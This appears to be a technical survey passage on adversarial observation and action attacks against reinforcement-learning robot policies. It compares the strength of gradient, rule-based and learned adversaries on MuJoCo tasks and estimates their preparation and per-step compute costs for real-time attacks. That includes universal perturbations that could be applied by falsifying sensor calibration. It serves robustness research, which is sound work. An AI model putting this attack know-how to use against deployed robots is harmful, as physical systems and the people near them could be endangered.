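SA-RL also takes later rewards into account, so its attacker can do less harm now to cause more later. In a hypothetical example, a walking robot has a single torque, which the victim would set to 0.2. By altering the observation, the attacker can move the torque anywhere between −0.4 and 0.5. The lowest torque slows the robot safely, while the highest makes it lunge forward, which earns extra reward but leaves it off balance, so that another perturbation at the next step can topple it.

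| Torque now | Reward now | Next reward, no attack | Next reward, under attack | Total if the attack stops | Total if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (unperturbed) | 10 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| −0.4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 | −20 | 21 | −9 |

MAD picks −0.4 because this changes the torque by 0.6 instead of 0.3. Min-Q also picks −0.4 because it assumes the attack stops after the current step, in which case the return would be 14 instead of 21. Only an attacker that accounts for its own next move finds the lunge, which lowers the total return to −9.

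This kind of weakness doesn't require a neural network. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it in a small grid with one target worth +1 and several traps worth −1 each. The victim's policy came from an exact table of values and always reached the target when nobody interfered. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly made the victim walk into a trap. Smoothing a policy network reduces its sensitivity to small changes, but it can't remove a weakness that comes from the task.

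### Splitting the work: PA-AD

SA-RL must choose 111 numbers at every step on Ant, and it learns only from rewards how each of them affects the victim. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split this job in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning decides what the victim should do, and a gradient search finds an observation that makes the victim do it. For continuous actions, the director names a target action $\hat a$, and the search solves

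$$\hat s=\arg\min_{s'\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(s')-\hat a\|.$$

The victim then acts on $\hat s$, and the director receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed. In the example above, the director would learn to choose 0.5 first and then a toppling torque. On Ant it chooses eight numbers per step instead of 111. Unlike SA-RL, this attack needs access to the victim's weights.

For finite sets of states and actions, Sun and colleagues proved that a best possible director produces a best possible adversary. They also proved that some worst-case attack always pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to search over directions. That search may not be enough for torques, because a moderate error can do more harm than a large one. Having the director name a target action avoids this problem, since the target can lie anywhere. The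 proof of optimality also assumes that the inner search finds the best observation, which a gradient search through a neural network may miss.

### Ordinary and hardened PPO policies

The attacks in both papers targeted the same kinds of PPO victims at the same budgets: 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Training penalized the hardened victims, SA-PPO, whenever a small change in the observation changed their action distribution. Every figure below is an average over 50 episodes.

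| Victim | Unattacked | Uniform noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
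| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

Against ordinary policies, gradient attacks caused much of the loss of return that the stronger learned adversary caused: 44% to 68% of it for MAD and 66% to 85% for Robust Sarsa. The attacks often also differed in the behavior they produced. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa nearly stopped the robots, while SA-RL made them travel in the wrong direction.

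Against hardened policies, Robust Sarsa still caused 90% of the largest known loss on Hopper, but only 31% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Walker2d and 16% on Ant. MAD caused almost no loss on HalfCheetah, and on Ant the return was higher under MAD than without an attack. This is to be expected, since SA-PPO's training penalty discourages exactly the changes in action that MAD searches for. Robust Sarsa also has to act through the actor, which the penalty makes less responsive, whereas a learned adversary can combine many small errors over hundreds of steps.

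The SA-RL figures are the lowest returns from a search over 100 to 200 adversaries for each victim. For SA-PPO on Ant, this search still fell far short of the worst case: SA-RL reduced the return to 2,511, while PA-AD reduced it to −1,296. Zhang and colleagues attacked 28 policies, including some with memory and some trained alongside an adversary, and Robust Sarsa left a lower return than SA-RL in five cases. Four of those five victims had trained against a learned adversary.

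In a newer test at the same budgets, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found similar results for ordinary policies, reported in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. A learned adversary left the lowest return on all four robots. PA-AD was stronger on Walker2d and Ant, and SA-RL was stronger on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the return was 79 under SA-RL, 756 under Robust Sarsa and 823 under PA-AD.

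### PPO and SAC under eight attacks

Nakanishi and colleagues provide the broadest comparison at equal budgets, covering uniform noise, three gradient attacks and four learned adversaries (SA-RL and PA-AD, each trained once with PPO and once with SAC). Their PGD attack lowers the $V$ critic's estimate for PPO victims and the $Q$ critic's for SAC victims. The table gives returns for ordinary policies, with standard deviations over 20 episodes. The last column gives the lowest return among the four learned adversaries.

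| Victim and $\epsilon$ | Unattacked | Uniform noise | MAD | PGD | Robust Sarsa | Strongest learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,917 ± 136 | 5,674 ± 139 | 3,821 ± 248 | 3,447 ± 143 | 4,448 ± 134 | −128 ± 31 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 10,985 ± 117 | 6,411 ± 273 | 3,288 ± 154 | 3,424 ± 171 | 4,215 ± 247 | −51 ± 267 |
| PPO, Hopper, 0.075 | 3,018 ± 879 | 3,122 ± 743 | 2,463 ± 742 | 3,569 ± 40 | 1,360 ± 227 | 871 ± 146 |
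| SAC, Hopper, 0.075 | 3,199 ± 1 | 3,213 ± 6 | 3,194 ± 391 | 3,281 ± 12 | 3,337 ± 5 | 2,979 ± 1 |
| PPO, Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,895 ± 802 | 3,953 ± 968 | 3,921 ± 724 | 3,847 ± 857 | 2,140 ± 1,256 | 540 ± 1,203 |
| SAC, Walker2d, 0.05 | 5,866 ± 47 | 5,601 ± 1,086 | 4,288 ± 2,280 | 3,550 ± 2,427 | 2,732 ± 2,710 | 337 ± 567 |
| PPO, Ant, 0.15 | 5,628 ± 440 | 5,586 ± 305 | 2,968 ± 1,391 | 3,813 ± 147 | 1,975 ± 1,788 | −404 ± 139 |
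| SAC, Ant, 0.15 | 6,583 ± 1,852 | 996 ± 1,076 | −27 ± 74 | −23 ± 53 | −106 ± 370 | −1,953 ± 1,213 |

Attacks on the PPO victim in HalfCheetah followed the usual order of strength. Noise removed 4% of its return, PGD removed 42%, and the strongest learned adversary removed all of it, leaving a return of −128. The robot did not necessarily run backwards, because the torque penalty alone could produce that return.

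In every row of the table except SAC on Hopper, the best gradient attack caused 41% to 78% as much loss of return as the strongest learned adversary. Robust Sarsa was the best gradient attack in five of the eight rows. In six rows, noise caused at most 5% as much loss as the strongest learned adversary.

Under Robust Sarsa, SAC on Walker2d had an average return of 2,732 with a standard deviation of 2,710. Few episodes can have had returns near the average. A roughly equal mix of early falls and almost normal walks would give these figures. On HalfCheetah, where a bad posture never ends the episode, the standard deviations are much smaller. The standard deviations understate the uncertainty about each training algorithm, because every row describes one policy, the median of several training runs.

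Uniform noise cut SAC's return on Ant from 6,583 to 996 but barely affected PPO, probably because the SAC policy is sensitive to its inputs. When Nakanishi and colleagues trained SAC with a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's, its return under noise was 6,117. Robust Sarsa still reduced that policy's return to 937, and PA-AD reduced it to 68.

None of the eight attacks reduced SAC's return on Hopper by more than 7%, and several raised it slightly. Under the four learned adversaries, the return was between 2,979 and 3,166. Nakanishi and colleagues connect SAC's general robustness on Hopper and Walker2d with its bonus for randomness, which earlier theory links to robustness against changes in dynamics and rewards. But the bonus can't be enough on its own, because ordinary SAC collapsed on Walker2d under a learned adversary, even though the attack budget was smaller.

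**PGD sometimes beats the learned adversaries.** Nakanishi and colleagues tested 20 SAC-type victims, five on each robot, and min-Q PGD left the lowest return for seven. Most of these wins are small or within the noise of 20 episodes. The one large, clear win was on HalfCheetah, against a policy trained with their own method, VALT-EPS. The policy's return was 4,647 under PGD and 5,216 under the strongest learned adversary, with standard deviations below 200. VALT-EPS trains against PGD steps, which gives min-Q the well-matched critic described earlier. An ideal learned adversary could reproduce whatever PGD does, so when PGD wins clearly, the learned adversary has not reached the worst case.

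The adversary's training algorithm can matter as much as its design. SA-RL left a PPO policy on Hopper with a return of 871 when the adversary was trained with PPO, and 2,828 when it was trained with SAC. Against an ordinary SAC policy on HalfCheetah, the SAC-trained adversary was stronger, leaving a return of −51 compared with 936 for the PPO-trained one. A single learned adversary is therefore a poor benchmark, because neither algorithm reliably produces the stronger attack.

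### What simple rules can do

Liu and colleagues applied their noise rules to PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC policies on Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper, with budgets of up to 200% of the size of the space or of the current value. The sign-opposing rule was usually the most harmful, and pushing each number in the direction of its sign was the least. Drawing a random sign for each coordinate was slightly more harmful than drawing one sign for the whole vector.

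In Ant, this order reversed for action attacks. Pushing torques against their sign raised the return for most algorithms, while pushing them further in the same direction was one of the most harmful rules. This agrees with the earlier differential-evolution search, in which overpowered legs did the most harm to Ant. Ant's reward also penalizes torque heavily, so weaker torques directly reduce that penalty. If weakening a policy's actions improves its return, the policy wasn't optimal, as Liu and colleagues also point out.

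Observation attacks did most of their damage at small budgets. On HalfCheetah, the largest drops came between 0 and 10%, and across environments the effect generally levelled off above about 50%. Action attacks did little at 5% but kept lowering the return as the budget grew. For the rule that opposes each value's sign, simple arithmetic may explain the difference. At 100% of the current value, the policy receives only zeros in every state, so it has already lost all information about the robot. The same rule applied to actions can do further harm above 100%, where it starts to reverse the motors.

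TD3 and SAC withstood the heuristic attacks best. DDPG was the most vulnerable, especially on Ant, but when Ant is excluded, TRPO was the most vulnerable. Liu and colleagues suggest that TD3 and SAC benefit from their paired critics, which reduce overestimation of values, and from the randomness in their training, but they didn't test either explanation.

SAC's good result seems to conflict with its collapse under uniform noise on Ant in Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments. How the two groups scaled their noise may explain part of the difference. Noise proportional to the current value leaves most of Ant's readings unchanged because they are zero, while Nakanishi and colleagues' noise can alter all 111.

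Liu and colleagues also tested three gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD on observations, and MAS on actions. PGD used 25 steps because more made no significant difference. DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to the observation attacks. Under MAS, most algorithms performed similarly, but SAC lost a large part of its return even at small budgets. An algorithm's robustness to rule-based attacks therefore didn't predict how well it withstood gradient attacks. The cause of SAC's weakness to MAS remains unknown. MAS can use a $Q$ critic to find harmful actions, but DDPG and TD3 also have critics and didn't show the same weakness.

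The gradient attacks lowered returns much more steeply as their budgets grew, but this doesn't measure the advantage of gradients, because no conversion makes the two kinds of budget equal in every state. For an observation of (2.0, 0.1, 0), a rule with a budget of 25% of the current value can change the coordinates by (0.5, 0.025, 0), while an attack with a fixed $\epsilon$ of 0.15 can change each one by 0.15. The rule can move the first coordinate more than three times as far, but it can't change the last.

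Liu and colleagues also give a less convincing reason for avoiding a direct comparison: the rules only add noise, while the gradient attacks optimise. A direct comparison should measure the effect of that difference. It would need to hold the rules to the same perturbation bounds as the gradient attacks, as Nakanishi and colleagues did with uniform noise. Nakanishi and colleagues didn't include a sign-opposing rule, so its strength under equal bounds remains unclear.

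### Choosing which coordinates to perturb

Two attacks on simulated four-legged robots use reinforcement learning for a narrower task than SA-RL does. STAR comes from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and AGMR from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*. Both take the sign of each coordinate's change from a one-step gradient, as FGSM does. A network trained to minimise the victim's return then marks the coordinates that matter in the present state:

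$$\eta_i=\epsilon\,m_i(s)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\Big),\qquad m_i(s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if the network marks coordinate } i,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.75$, a marked coordinate moves by 0.075 and every other coordinate by 0.025. These attacks fall between gradient attacks and learned adversaries because the whole-episode return determines the size of each change but not its direction.

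In STAR, $\beta$ is a fixed setting. AGMR computes it from the average gradient in the marked coordinates, $\bar g_1$, and in the others, $\bar g_2$:

$$\beta=\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\bar g_1}{\bar g_1+\bar g_2}\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, so this formula keeps $\beta$ between 0.5 and about 0.73. Zhang, Duan and colleagues say $\beta$ approaches 1 when the marked coordinates dominate, but the published formula can't produce values that high.

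Neither attack changes any coordinate by the full amount allowed. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, making a smaller change in one doesn't allow a larger change in another. Any advantage over FGSM must therefore come from making smaller changes where a full-sized change would help the victim or weaken the rest of the attack.

STAR had an advantage in its tests against PPO policies. DI²-FGSM, the strongest of the other attacks, applies random transformations to the input before computing each gradient. The table shows average reward per step over 20 episodes.

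| Robot and $\epsilon$ | Unattacked | Uniform noise | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal, 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.947 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

On both robots, STAR caused about 19% more reward loss than DI²-FGSM. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report that STAR reduced ANYmal's reward by 45.4%, but the rewards in the table give a reduction of 37.4%. The published percentages for ANYmal match the reward loss divided by Aliengo's unattacked reward instead of ANYmal's. This error makes every attack on ANYmal look stronger but doesn't change their ranking.

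The evidence for STAR is its measured performance, because the theory behind it doesn't explain its gain. The theory gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Both depend on a sum over all actions of the attacked policy's probability minus the clean policy's probability. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is always zero. The stated necessary condition therefore always holds, and the stated sufficient condition holds only when the attack has no effect on the policy.

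The evidence for AGMR is weaker. At $\epsilon=0.125$, ANYmal's average reward was lowest under AGMR on flat ground, hills and obstacles, but each average comes from only ten episodes. On obstacles, the reward was 0.486 ± 0.572 under AGMR and 0.588 ± 0.458 under the strongest gradient attack. The differences on all three terrains could be due to chance. Another attack caused as many falls as AGMR on two of the terrains.

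Neither comparison includes SA-RL or PA-AD. The results show that a learned mask can improve on gradient attacks, at least in STAR's case, but they don't show how much of the possible damage these attacks cause.

### When a failed attack is evidence of robustness

A successful attack proves that a policy is vulnerable at the given budget. If an attack fails, the policy may still be vulnerable to a different search, so the return under the failed attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. How strongly a failure suggests that the policy is robust depends on why the attack failed.

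The Walker2d policy that Nakanishi and colleagues call Robust-PPO, trained with the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO, looked robust under six of the eight attacks but failed under the other two. It scored 4,323 without an attack, and noise, MAD, PGD and Robust Sarsa all left it above 4,000. Learned adversaries trained with PPO reduced it only to 4,101 and 3,967, but those trained with SAC reduced it to 293 and 281. The lowest result has a standard deviation of 898, which is about what one would see if the policy failed almost every time, with 19 of the 20 episodes ending near 75 and one near 4,200.

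If a gradient attack does less harm than random noise at the same budget, we can tell without running a stronger attack that its search or objective has failed. When Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a critic-based attack on SA-PPO in Hopper, the return was 3,789, slightly above the unattacked 3,705, while noise lowered it to 2,710. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Hopper, PGD on the $V$ critic raised the return of ordinary PPO, although Robust Sarsa cut it by more than half.

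Another sign that an attack has missed the worst case is that its harm shrinks as the budget grows. A larger budget can't make the true worst case less harmful, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller budget does. Liu and colleagues found that harm from their rule-based attacks increased steadily with the budget, while harm from gradient attacks fluctuated around a rising trend. If harm drops by more than the sampling noise, the attack has failed to find perturbations at the larger budget that are as harmful as those it found at a smaller one.

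An attack may also achieve its own objective without doing harm. The ordinary Walker2d policy of Li and colleagues kept 4,507 of its 4,662 points under MAD, but only 336 under PA-AD. The return alone doesn't show why MAD did so little damage, but measuring how far each attack moved the actions would. If MAD moved them further than PA-AD did, the problem was its objective, because large changes in action were harmless. If MAD moved them less, the problem was its search.

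Training against a weak attack can leave a policy more vulnerable to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a Hopper policy that had been trained against the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. That attack reduced the policy's return only from 2,755 to 2,681, but the SA-RL attack reduced it to 291. An ordinary PPO policy kept a return of 636 under SA-RL.

A small percentage loss may also reflect a low return before the attack. Li and colleagues trained an Ant policy to maximise its return under the strongest adversary they could compute. It lost less than 4% under attack, but it earned only 1,709 undisturbed, compared with 5,381 for the ordinary policy, a drop that the percentage does not show. The training still gave real protection, as the policy's worst return was 1,648 and the ordinary policy's was −3,107.

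Evidence of robustness is strongest when attacks with different weaknesses all fail. Among ordinary policies, SAC on Hopper comes closest to this standard. MAD needs no critic, Robust Sarsa doesn't rely on the victim's own critic, and SA-RL needs no gradients through the victim. All three failed against it, as did both training algorithms for the learned adversaries. A guarantee would need a bound that covers every observation in the box. Convex relaxations can bound how far a network's output moves, but it is hard to turn this into a useful guarantee about the return because the theorem connecting the two is informative only when the action distribution barely changes.

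## What each attack costs to prepare and to run

Learned adversaries usually do the most damage, but the attacker has to train them first, and a strong gradient attack may take longer to compute than the robot takes to act. An attack can require four things: access to the victim's weights, critic, outputs or rewards; preparation before the attack starts; computation at each control step; and a number of episodes or queries.

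Which of these matters most depends on who is attacking. Developers testing their own policy have its weights and can pause the simulator, so they mainly care about total computing time. An outsider attacking a moving robot may have only a few milliseconds per step and no way to test how the policy would respond to other observations.

In the table, $K$ is the number of gradient steps, $n$ the number of random candidates, $d$ the number of inputs, $m$ the number of random directions and $H$ the length of the look-ahead window.

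| Attack | Access | Preparation | Work at each step | Episodes or queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The signal itself | None | Simple arithmetic | None |
| Random noise | The signal and its scale | None | One random draw | None |
| Sampling ranked by a critic | Actor's outputs, $Q$ critic | None | $n$ forward passes through both | $n$ queries per step |
| Finite differences | Actor's outputs, a loss to score them | None | $d+1$ or $2d$ evaluations | As many queries per step |
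| Simultaneous perturbation | Actor's outputs, a loss to score them | None | $2m$ evaluations | $2m$ queries per step |
| Reused observation perturbation | Actor's outputs, $Q$ values | Gradient estimates at 12 early steps | One addition per input | Queries at those steps |
| Random search, differential evolution, CMA-ES | Rewards | Search over whole episodes | One operation per coordinate | Often thousands of episodes |
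| Bayesian optimisation | Rewards | Search, plus fitting a model | One operation per coordinate | One or more episodes per trial |
| FGSM | Weights of the network it differentiates | None | 1 forward and backward pass | None |
| PGD on the action, DAPGD, MAD | Actor's weights | None | $K$ forward and backward passes | None |
| Min-Q, min-V | Critic's weights, and the actor's for min-Q | None | $K$ forward and backward passes | None |
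| Robust Sarsa | Actor's weights, rewards | Training a critic, up to 30 times | $K$ forward and backward passes | Recorded episodes |
| MAS | Action distribution or $Q$ critic | None | One or more gradient steps on the action | None |
| LAS | As for MAS, plus a copy of the simulator | None | About $(H+1)/2$ simulated steps, with a gradient at each | Simulated steps only |
| STAR, AGMR | Actor's weights, rewards | Training a mask network | One gradient pass, one pass through the mask | Training episodes |
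| SA-RL | True states, rewards | Training an adversary, often many times | One forward pass | Training episodes |
| PA-AD | Actor's weights, rewards | Training a director | One forward pass, then a gradient search | Training episodes |
| Learned $Q_{adv}$ on actions | Actions, rewards | Training a critic | A gradient search over the action | Training episodes |

The entry for LAS reflects its replanning. With a five-step window, LAS simulates five steps ahead, then four, three, two and one, for a total of 15 simulated steps for every five real ones.

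Queries are much easier to make if the attacker has a private copy of the policy, which can evaluate 200 perturbed observations in one batch. A deployed robot acts on every observation it receives, so an attacker can't test 18 versions of the current observation on it and then choose the most damaging. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rule out live black-box attacks for this reason.

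### Counting passes and measuring time

Schott and colleagues estimate the cost of gradient attacks in passes through the network. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, while PGD and DAPGD need tens to hundreds. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that has a chosen effect, needs thousands or tens of thousands. They list MAD at one forward and one backward pass, which is too low because MAD's first step is random and only the second can follow a gradient.

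The number of passes predicts running time fairly well within one family of attacks, but not across families. In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues used an ordinary cloud processor to time attacks on a policy that plays the video game Pong. FGSM took 6 ms per perturbation, and PGD with 20 steps took 94 ms, about 16 times as long. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 716 ms for 1,000 steps, or 0.7 ms per step, compared with 4.7 ms per step for PGD, so the implementation mattered as well as the number of steps.

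An attack that uses more computation doesn't always do more harm. On a PPO policy for the MuJoCo Walker, Ali and colleagues measured an average return of 52 under FGSM and 71 under PGD, at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Returns this low suggest that the robot fell almost at once under both attacks, so PGD could not make the result any worse. Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d policy kept a return of 2,869 under MAD at the larger budget of 0.05, so the two experiments evidently differed in more than the attack. Extra steps can do more harm when FGSM leaves the robot standing. In the STAR tests on the four-legged Aliengo, 20 steps of PGD reduced reward by about twice as much as FGSM.

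### The time limit on Walker2d

To attack every step of a moving robot, the attacker must finish each perturbation before the next action is due. Tekgul and Marchal write the limit as

$$T_{\max}=\frac{1}{f}-t_{\text{response}},$$

where $f$ is the number of observations per second and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the policy takes to compute an action and carry it out. For Walker2d they found a limit of 7.9 ms, which corresponds to about 125 observations per second and a response time of roughly 0.1 ms. The limit depends on the robot. HalfCheetah's steps last 50 ms, so an attack that is too slow for Walker2d may have plenty of time there.

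Tekgul and Marchal timed four attacks on PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained for Walker2d and Humanoid. The first, FGSM, computes a new perturbation at each step. The second, OSFW, comes from the same work by Pan and colleagues as the reused perturbation in the table. In each episode, OSFW averages the gradients over the first states, takes the sign of the average, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later observation in that episode.

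The other two attacks use a universal perturbation, a single vector computed in advance that the attacker adds to every observation in every episode. OSFW(U) is OSFW with the gradients taken from a recorded episode instead of the current one. The fourth attack, UAP, searches for the vector more carefully:

1. Record the states of one episode and copy the victim's critic.
2. Start with a perturbation $r$ of zero.
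3. Go through the recorded states. Wherever $r$ has not yet lowered the critic's estimate by more than a set amount $\alpha$, find the smallest addition that does, so that $V(s+r)+\alpha<V(s)$. Add it to $r$ and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat until $r$ succeeds on 95% of the states or the search reaches its limit on iterations.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current input and takes the shortest step that would have the desired effect. The published pseudocode changes $r$ only where $r$ already succeeds. This is the reverse of the paper's version for discrete actions and is presumably a misprint.

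| Attack | Preparation, Walker2d | Computation, Walker2d | Preparation, Humanoid | Computation, Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 0.31 ms per step | None | 0.35 ms per step |
| OSFW | None | 20 ms, once per episode | None | 20 ms, once per episode |
| UAP | 8.75 s | 0.029 ms per step | 35.9 s | 0.024 ms per step |
| OSFW(U) | 20 ms | 0.029 ms per step | 20 ms | 0.024 ms per step |

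FGSM uses 4% of the time available on Walker2d, so an attacker with the weights and a workstation can keep up with the robot without a universal perturbation. The advantage of a universal perturbation is that it needs no network during the attack. An attacker can add the same 17 numbers to every observation just by falsifying the sensor calibration.

Humanoid's standard observation has 376 numbers, 22 times as many as Walker2d's, but FGSM took only 13% longer on it. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all inputs in one backward pass, whereas one-sided finite differences would need 377 evaluations on Humanoid and 18 on Walker2d.

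OSFW misses the limit, so Tekgul and Marchal don't count it as a real-time attack. On these robots the delay hardly matters, because OSFW computes its perturbation only once per episode. Twenty milliseconds is two and a half steps of Walker2d, and an attacker who applied the perturbation three steps late would still perturb almost all of a 1,000-step episode. The delay is an obstacle on Pong, where the same calculation took five seconds or more.

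The preparation times include computation but evidently not the time spent recording the data. At 125 observations per second, a full Walker2d episode of 1,000 steps takes eight seconds to record. That is about as long as the UAP search and 400 times as long as the 20 ms for OSFW(U).

Tekgul and Marchal tested these low-compute attacks at perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.2, averaging returns over 50 episodes. On Humanoid, FGSM reduced the return most. On Walker2d, UAP overtook FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above, so a fixed perturbation can reduce the return more than one recomputed from the gradient at every step. But they concluded that all these attacks need a budget of about 0.2 to be effective, four times the 0.05 that other experiments use on Walker2d.

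This is probably because all four attacks lower the $V$ critic's estimate and so share the weakness of min-V. Tekgul and Marchal recognise this and propose a universal perturbation that changes the actor's output instead, but they don't test it. It would take just as little computation to apply, so their results don't show how much harm a universal perturbation can do at small budgets.

The timings also use a budget of 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that the attacks need. FGSM requires the same computation at any budget, but the search for UAP may well be shorter at 0.2, because a larger perturbation should reach the 95% target sooner.

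### Why times from different papers don't compare

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer times for attacks with similar names on similar robots. The paper's own attack, AAT, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the recent states, actions and perturbations and produces the next perturbation in a single forward pass. AAT is close to a learned adversary because its training uses estimates of how much each perturbation lowers the victim's later rewards, but it learns from recorded episodes.

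| Time per perturbation | Humanoid | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.3 ms | 9.6 ms | 7.8 ms |
| AdvRL-GAN, an earlier trained generator | 10.6 ms | 15.4 ms | 16.8 ms |
| AAT | 1.5 ms | 2.1 ms | 2.6 ms |

On Walker, FGSM took 25 times as long in He and colleagues' experiment as in Tekgul and Marchal's. Two differences probably account for most of this. He and colleagues attacked victim policies that took a stack of four 84-by-84 colour images as input, or 84,672 numbers, and processed them with convolutional layers. Their version of FGSM also took several gradient steps, which makes it closer to what this report calls PGD. Their graphics cards were newer, though, which should have made their attack faster.

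These times also cannot be compared with the 7.9 ms limit, which applies to the Walker2d task that Tekgul and Marchal used. He and colleagues used a different set of simulated tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite.

In the paper, AAT was three to five times as fast as FGSM, partly because FGSM took extra gradient steps. If FGSM took five steps, a number assumed here for illustration, each step would have taken between 1.3 and 1.9 ms, less than AAT on all three robots. Trained attackers can also be slow. AdvRL-GAN was slower than FGSM in every case, which He and colleagues attribute to the network that rebuilds the whole input.

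He and colleagues also report conflicting times for AAT and don't explain the difference. Their main comparison gives 2.1 ms, but a separate test of how far back AAT should look gives 125 ms for the default setting on Hopper, about 60 times as long. If 125 ms is the time for one perturbation, AAT is too slow for most robots.

### PGD over an episode, and one generation of evolution

PGD with 25 steps, the number that Liu and colleagues used, needs 25 forward and backward passes per observation. Over an episode of 1,000 steps this makes

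$$25\times 1{,}000=25{,}000\ \text{forward and backward passes}.$$

Tekgul and Marchal measured 0.31 ms per pass for FGSM on Walker2d. At that speed, each step takes 7.75 ms, just inside the limit of 7.9 ms, and the whole episode takes 7.75 seconds of computation. At Humanoid's 0.35 ms per pass, a step takes 8.75 ms. The actual margin on Walker2d is smaller, because the measured passes went through the critic alone, while min-Q has to differentiate through both critic and actor. DAPGD's 50 or 100 gradient steps would take about 16 or 31 ms, too long for Walker2d but short enough for a robot with 50 ms time steps, like HalfCheetah's.

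An attacker can't shorten PGD's running time much by adding processors, because each gradient step starts where the last one ended. Random candidates are independent of each other, so an attacker with a copy of the networks can evaluate hundreds at once. Sampling may therefore use more computation in total than PGD and still finish sooner.

Differential evolution does nearly all its work in advance. In the search by Otomo and colleagues for harmful joint faults, one generation on Ant takes 12,000 episodes. At up to 1,000 steps each, this makes

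$$ 12{,}000\times1{,}000=12\ \text{million steps at most}.$$

The total is lower if falls end episodes early. It doubles if the attacker also remeasures every existing candidate, as in the published pseudocode. On Humanoid, with 255 candidates, a generation takes 25,500 episodes, or 51,000 if existing candidates are remeasured.

Every simulated step needs a forward pass through the actor, so one generation on Ant runs the actor as often as PGD does while attacking 480 full episodes, and the simulator must also compute the physics. The whole search on Ant took nearly 21 hours. On a physical robot, 12 million steps of 0.05 seconds would take about a week of continuous walking, not including time for repairs.

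An attacker can work without the victim's network weights, but must then run episodes to learn what the weights would have let it learn from gradients.

Learned adversaries also require many episodes to prepare. For AAT, He and colleagues collected 40,000, a fifth each from FGSM, three other gradient-based attacks and random noise. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 40 million steps, equivalent to three or four generations of differential evolution on Ant. The attack improved markedly up to about 30,000 episodes and only slowly beyond 35,000.

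SA-RL's search trains 100 to 200 adversaries per victim. If each took a million steps to train (an illustrative figure), the search would take 100 to 200 million steps, the equivalent of 8 to 17 generations of differential evolution. An attacker who trains only one adversary avoids most of these steps but should expect a weaker adversary than the published one.

Episodes can also be scarce because the victim's owner limits access. He et al. consider an owner who allows each user 1,000 episodes per day, so 40,000 episodes would take 40 days. In their test of this situation on two video games, AAT trained on 10,000 recorded episodes did more harm than an AdvRL-GAN trained on 10,000 live episodes in daily batches. However, the recordings came from episodes in which an earlier attack had already cut the victim's reward by 50% to 80%, so someone had to attack the victim thousands of times to make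 them.

### Spreading the cost of preparation

Preparation is a fixed cost, so its share in each perturbation shrinks the longer the attack runs. If an attack takes a time $P$ to prepare and $c$ to run at each step, its average cost over $N$ steps is

$$\frac{P}{N}+c.$$

An attack that needs preparation therefore becomes cheaper than one that needs none, but costs $c'$ per step, after

$$N^*=\frac{P}{c'-c}\ \text{steps}.$$

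On Walker2d, UAP takes 8.75 seconds to prepare and then saves 0.281 ms per step compared with FGSM, so it makes up its preparation time after about 31,000 steps, or 31 full episodes. On Humanoid, this takes about 110,000 steps. OSFW(U) makes up its preparation time on Walker2d after only 71 steps, which is less than a second of walking.

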